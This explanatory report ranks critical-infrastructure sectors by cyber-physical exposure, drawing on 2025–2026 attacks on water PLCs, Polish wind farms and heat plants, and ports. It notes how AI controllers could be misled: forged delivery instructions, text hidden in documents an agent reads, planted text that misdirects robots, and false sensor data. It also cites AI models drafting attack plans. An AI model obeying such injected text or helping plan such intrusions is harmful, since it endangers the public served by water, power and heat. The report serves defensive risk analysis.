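In late July 2026, intruders disrupted water utilities in at least seven US states. On 30 July, the FBI and EPA warned of the attacks in *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026). The utilities had reported incidents since 27 July, all involving two series of Rockwell Automation PLCs. The intruders reached the PLCs over the internet and changed their passwords and network addresses, so staff could no longer monitor the equipment or, in some cases, control it.

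The physical effects included flooding and loss of pressure. When pressure falls, untreated groundwater can seep into the pipes. A CISA (2026) bulletin issued the same day reported boil-water notices and utilities that had to keep running their equipment by hand. The city of Braham, Minnesota, had to take its treatment plant offline temporarily (*FBI, EPA warn of cyberattacks targeting PLCs at multiple U.S. water utilities*, Environmental Science and Engineering Magazine).

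The number of utilities affected is less certain. CISA later said that attackers had targeted more than 100 internet-exposed systems during July, according to Food Manufacturing's *Water System PLCs Flooded by Cyber Attacks* (2026). The headline of SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) calls these systems utilities, but one utility can own several systems, and a targeted system was not necessarily breached. No agency appears to have published a count of breached utilities.

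SecureWorld also reports that attacks occurred in at least 12 states and that CISA said none had caused significant disruption. CISA's statement is consistent with the flooding and boil-water notices only if "significant" excludes local effects lasting a few days.

*CISA Warns Water Utilities* (Paganini, 2026) reports that many of the PLCs were connected directly to cellular modems with no firewall. Vendors and contractors had installed some modems without recording them, so CISA advised even utilities with mature security to check for unknown connections. The FBI and EPA noticed that outside companies had set up similar networks for several victims, which could let an attacker reuse a method that worked at one site on others. Contractors can therefore create the same weakness at many sites, as a widely used AI model can.

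Another campaign had been under way since at least March. *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (FBI, CISA and others, 2026), updated on 22 July, describes attacks on water, energy and local government. The notice about the late July attacks doesn't identify the attackers, so the two campaigns may be unrelated.

The Iranian-affiliated group altered the PLCs' programs and the data on operators' screens. Some changes disabled alarms and shutdown logic, which allowed equipment to enter unsafe conditions without warning. At one site, the altered program kept the equipment running but overrode the instructions that held it within safe limits. A shutdown rule stored in the main PLC is therefore not an independent safeguard, because an intruder who can rewrite the PLC can remove the rule.

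Access doesn't always lead to physical effects. *Closing the Applied Cybersecurity Gap in Critical Infrastructure* (Dursunoglu and Sulkalar, 2026) describes simulated attacks on a model water network. The attackers gained initial access in 247 trials, reached the operational technology (OT) in 172, and noticeably changed pressures or tank levels in 137. The researchers chose the rules that determined how far each attack progressed, so these figures don't predict what would happen at a real utility. They do show why separating office computers from pumps helps even after an intrusion.

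Water is fairly clearly the most exposed industry, because outsiders have recently reached many systems and caused physical effects. Reporting could exaggerate its lead, since US agencies had asked water utilities to report incidents, and private factories may keep similar ones quiet. Tanks and manual pumps limit the harm. In the late July attacks, the consequences depended partly on whether a utility could switch to manual operation.

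Wider use of AI in water treatment would add the risk of a wrong chemical dose. If an attacker falsified the readings that an AI controller uses to set chlorine, the controller might underdose a whole city's water while its records looked normal. A fixed minimum dose and a separate chlorine meter downstream would catch many such errors. Water falls to second place in the other ranking mainly because a power grid leaves much less time for such checks.

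### Electricity with many small generators

The owner or manufacturer of a rooftop solar system can often control it over the internet, and the system has none of the guards, engineers or control rooms that a large power station usually has. In March 2025 the security company Forescout disclosed 46 vulnerabilities in products from Sungrow, Growatt and SMA, three of the world's ten leading makers of solar inverters. Forescout (2025) found that attackers could have taken over Growatt inverters through Growatt's online service and gained full control of Sungrow inverters by another route. The makers have since fixed all the reported flaws.

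A flaw in a manufacturer's online service is especially serious because it may expose every customer at once. It is also easier to fix, since the manufacturer can correct its own servers without visiting each rooftop installation.

Forescout estimates that an attacker would need to control less than 2% of Europe's solar capacity to cause an emergency. Earlier research had found that control over 4.5 gigawatts could pull the grid's frequency down from its normal 50 hertz to 49, at which point operators must disconnect some customers. Europe had about 270 gigawatts of solar capacity, so the share is

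4.5 / 270 ≈ 1.7%

At 5 kW each, that is about 900,000 home systems. The calculation also assumes the hijacked inverters are running at full power. If they were producing 40% of their maximum, the attacker would need to control about 4.2% of capacity, and at night switching off solar panels would achieve nothing. The attacker would also have to act faster than reserve power could respond. The estimate is a reasonable warning about scale, but nobody has demonstrated such an attack on a real grid.

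Attackers sabotaged at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland on 29 December 2025, during a period of snowstorms, according to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, one of the country's three national cyber response teams. They destroyed software in the devices that connect each farm's substation to the local network company. The company could no longer monitor or control the farms remotely, but the farms continued to generate electricity.

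The farms' remote-access systems were open to the internet and did not require multi-factor authentication. Much of the equipment still had its factory passwords. Companies in the industry commonly reuse passwords across sites, so one stolen password may have given access to several farms. At least part of the sabotage seems to have been automated, working through each network's devices in order of address. The automated sabotage stopped if an attack on one device failed.

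At two sites the intruders also disabled protective relays, which are meant to be an independent safeguard. But the relays were on a network the intruders could reach and still had a built-in account with its default password.

CERT Polska concluded that the intruders had enough access to interrupt generation, but that losing all 30 farms would not have destabilised the national grid at the time. Forescout's scenario requires hijacking hundreds of thousands of home systems or a smaller number of large solar farms, so the number of hijacked sites alone is a poor guide to the effect on a grid.

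Electricity ranks just below water because outsiders can reach its equipment about as easily, but attacks through small generators have caused less physical harm. The Ukrainian blackouts came from attacks on substations and control rooms rather than small generators. Electricity would rank first if AI were more widely used. An AI controller might receive requests from thousands of solar owners, and in Xia's grid simulation, false solar data got nearly all unsafe requests past a conventional safety check. Large frequency swings can also develop within seconds. The main uncertainty is how much generation an attacker could command through one service before the operator cut it off.

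### Heating and buildings

The intruders also used one of the Polish wind farms to get into a plant that supplied heat to 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) reconstructs their route.

The wind farm used a cellular router to communicate with the network company over a private mobile network. A configuration error allowed any device on that network to contact any other. The intruders searched the mobile network and found a controller at the heat plant that still had its default password. From there they entered the plant's control network and explored it for about a week.

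On the morning of 29 December, the intruders stopped several PLCs and locked them with a password. A steam turbine and the system that treats the plant's water shut down. Customers kept their heat and electricity because the operators quickly reset the controllers and reloaded the programs from backups, even though the intruders were still in the network.

Contractors were doing maintenance that day, so the plant at first assumed they had made a mistake and reported the stoppage only for information. CERT Polska suspected sabotage because it knew of the other attacks. The reset had shortened the outage but also erased the controllers' logs, which made the cause harder to establish. A hasty recovery could destroy evidence of a hijacked AI controller in the same way.

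The plant had trusted a private network that outsiders were not supposed to be able to join. CERT Polska knows of no earlier attack that entered a control network this way, but it found that the same configuration error is widespread in Poland and believes it is common elsewhere. The FBI and EPA list private mobile networks among the ways to protect remote equipment. Such a network can still help if its owner prevents devices from contacting each other and the plant treats it as untrusted.

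The intruders also attacked a much larger plant that heats the homes of nearly half a million customers. Security software blocked the program they sent to destroy data on its computers. The intruders had shown an interest in the plant's industrial systems months earlier, so they may have wanted to do more than erase office files.

Heating ranks third because attackers have disrupted it more than once, including in Lviv in 2024. Buildings cool slowly, which gives staff hours to respond, and technicians can often open valves and run boilers by hand. Heating ranks lower with wider use of AI because staff usually have time to correct a wrong temperature setting. A hospital or laboratory that relies on controlled airflow would have less time. Confidence is low because the best evidence comes from heating plants, and ordinary buildings seldom report attacks on their ventilation.

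### Ports and freight

Between 2011 and 2013, drug traffickers used hackers to steal containers from the port of Antwerp. The traffickers hid drugs among ordinary cargo, and the hackers broke into the computers of companies at the port to find the containers and get the codes needed to collect them. Europol said in 2013 that the traffickers' drivers could then pick up the containers before the owners arrived.

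The terminal treated a valid release code as proof that the driver was entitled to the container, so staff and equipment handed it over. Better security on the crane controllers would have made no difference, because nobody had to take over a crane.

Attackers can also stop goods from moving. In July 2023, ransomware (software that locks up data until the victim pays) disabled the system that manages container terminals at Nagoya, one of Japan's busiest ports, and stopped container handling for about two and a half days. The cranes still worked, but terminal operators could not tell which containers to move or where.

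An AI controller that released containers would routinely read delivery instructions, customs papers and emails from other companies. An attacker might not need to steal a release code if a forged change of delivery instructions could cause the controller to issue a valid one. The controller would then be a confused deputy, using its own authority on the attacker's behalf. Because of this dependence on text from outsiders, ports would rank third in exposure if AI were used more widely, even though most of the harm would be delays and theft, with more danger if a tank of toxic chemicals were wrongly released.

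The Antwerp thefts would have been harder if the gate had checked the driver's identity and confirmed the collection with the owner through a known contact. There appears to be no documented case of a port letting an AI controller release containers without human approval, so the higher rank depends on ports making that change, which may happen slowly.

### Factories and warehouses

Factories vary too much to rank as one group. A packaging line may spoil a batch if someone changes its settings, while an industrial robot can injure a worker in under a second. Physical guards and emergency stops work whatever the robot's software does, as long as they do not depend on the same controller.

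Document-reading agents may already have unplanned access to some factories. *Ready or Not, AI Agents Are Here for OT*, an opinion article in Manufacturing Business Technology, says that most plants have not formally deployed AI agents but that engineers may run them on their own laptops. If an engineer is logged in to plant software, the agent can use the same access. In the article's invented example, an agent helps a technician restore a remote connection by removing a recent update, which also reopens a security hole. The example involves no attacker, but an attacker could exploit the same access by hiding an instruction in a document the agent reads.

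The article does not count such agents, and its estimate of formal deployment is only an impression. If unofficial use is common, factories belong higher in the present ranking. With wider use of AI, they stay in the middle. Many would gain more capable robots, which attackers could misdirect, as when planted text made robots break objects in a simulated kitchen. But most factories could stop a line without endangering the public.

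### Chemical plants

AI already has more direct authority over chemical processes than over most other industrial equipment, and a failure could be much harder to reverse. For example, if false readings led an AI controller like Fadhili's to circulate too little amine, more hydrogen sulphide, a poisonous acid gas, could remain in the product. A separate analyser on the outgoing gas could detect the problem and trigger a shutdown.

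Chemical plants rank sixth at present because their control networks are usually harder for outsiders to reach and because many plants have a safety instrumented system. The rank depends heavily on that system being independent. Sometimes it isn't, as intruders showed in 2017 when they reached the safety controllers at a Saudi petrochemical plant.

Chemical plants move to fourth with wider use of AI. Maintenance reports and suppliers' documents would give outsiders another way to influence the process, and Fadhili suggests that operators would get less practice at intervening by hand. Chemical plants would probably come first in a ranking by the worst possible accident, regardless of its likelihood.

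### Rail and data centres

Railways limit what a bad command can do. Signalling systems use separate logic, called interlocking, to prevent staff or scheduling software from setting conflicting routes. When something fails, the system normally stops the trains. An AI controller that planned timetables could cause long delays, but it should not be able to make two trains collide.

However, an attacker may only want to stop trains. In August 2023, people in Poland used radio equipment to send a false emergency signal, which stopped about 20 trains. The railway's old radio system did not check who had sent the signal. Trains resumed within hours and nobody was hurt. An AI scheduler would have little effect on the interlocking or the weakness in the radios, so rail ranks last for exposure if AI becomes more widely used. Driverless lines could rank higher if their AI could bypass the interlocking.

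Data centres are the least exposed of these industries at present, although Google gave AI control of cooling years before most other companies tried this. Temperatures can rise within minutes of a cooling failure, but servers slow down or switch off before they overheat badly. The operator can then restart them, having lost mostly computing time. Large operators also tend to have round-the-clock staff and strict limits on who can access the control network.

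That rank ignores customers who depend on the data centre. If a water plant's AI controller runs in a remote data centre, a cooling failure at the data centre could leave the plant without its controller. The consequences would depend on whether the plant could return to conventional control. Confidence in the rank is also low because companies publish little about attacks on their cooling and power systems.

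### Attackers' own use of AI

AI also makes it easier for attackers to reach plants, including those that don't use AI. The US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) reported in August that attackers were using AI-generated scripts to study Siemens PLCs in the United States and prepare attacks on them. The targeted sectors included manufacturing, energy, water and chemicals.

*AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the security company Frenos asked ten models to plan attacks on industrial systems. Three of them produced complete plans in about 90% of attempts, while the best downloadable model did so in 36%. The models received information about their targets and did not carry out the plans. Easier planning would probably matter most for small water utilities and solar owners, whose equipment was previously not worth an expert attacker's time.
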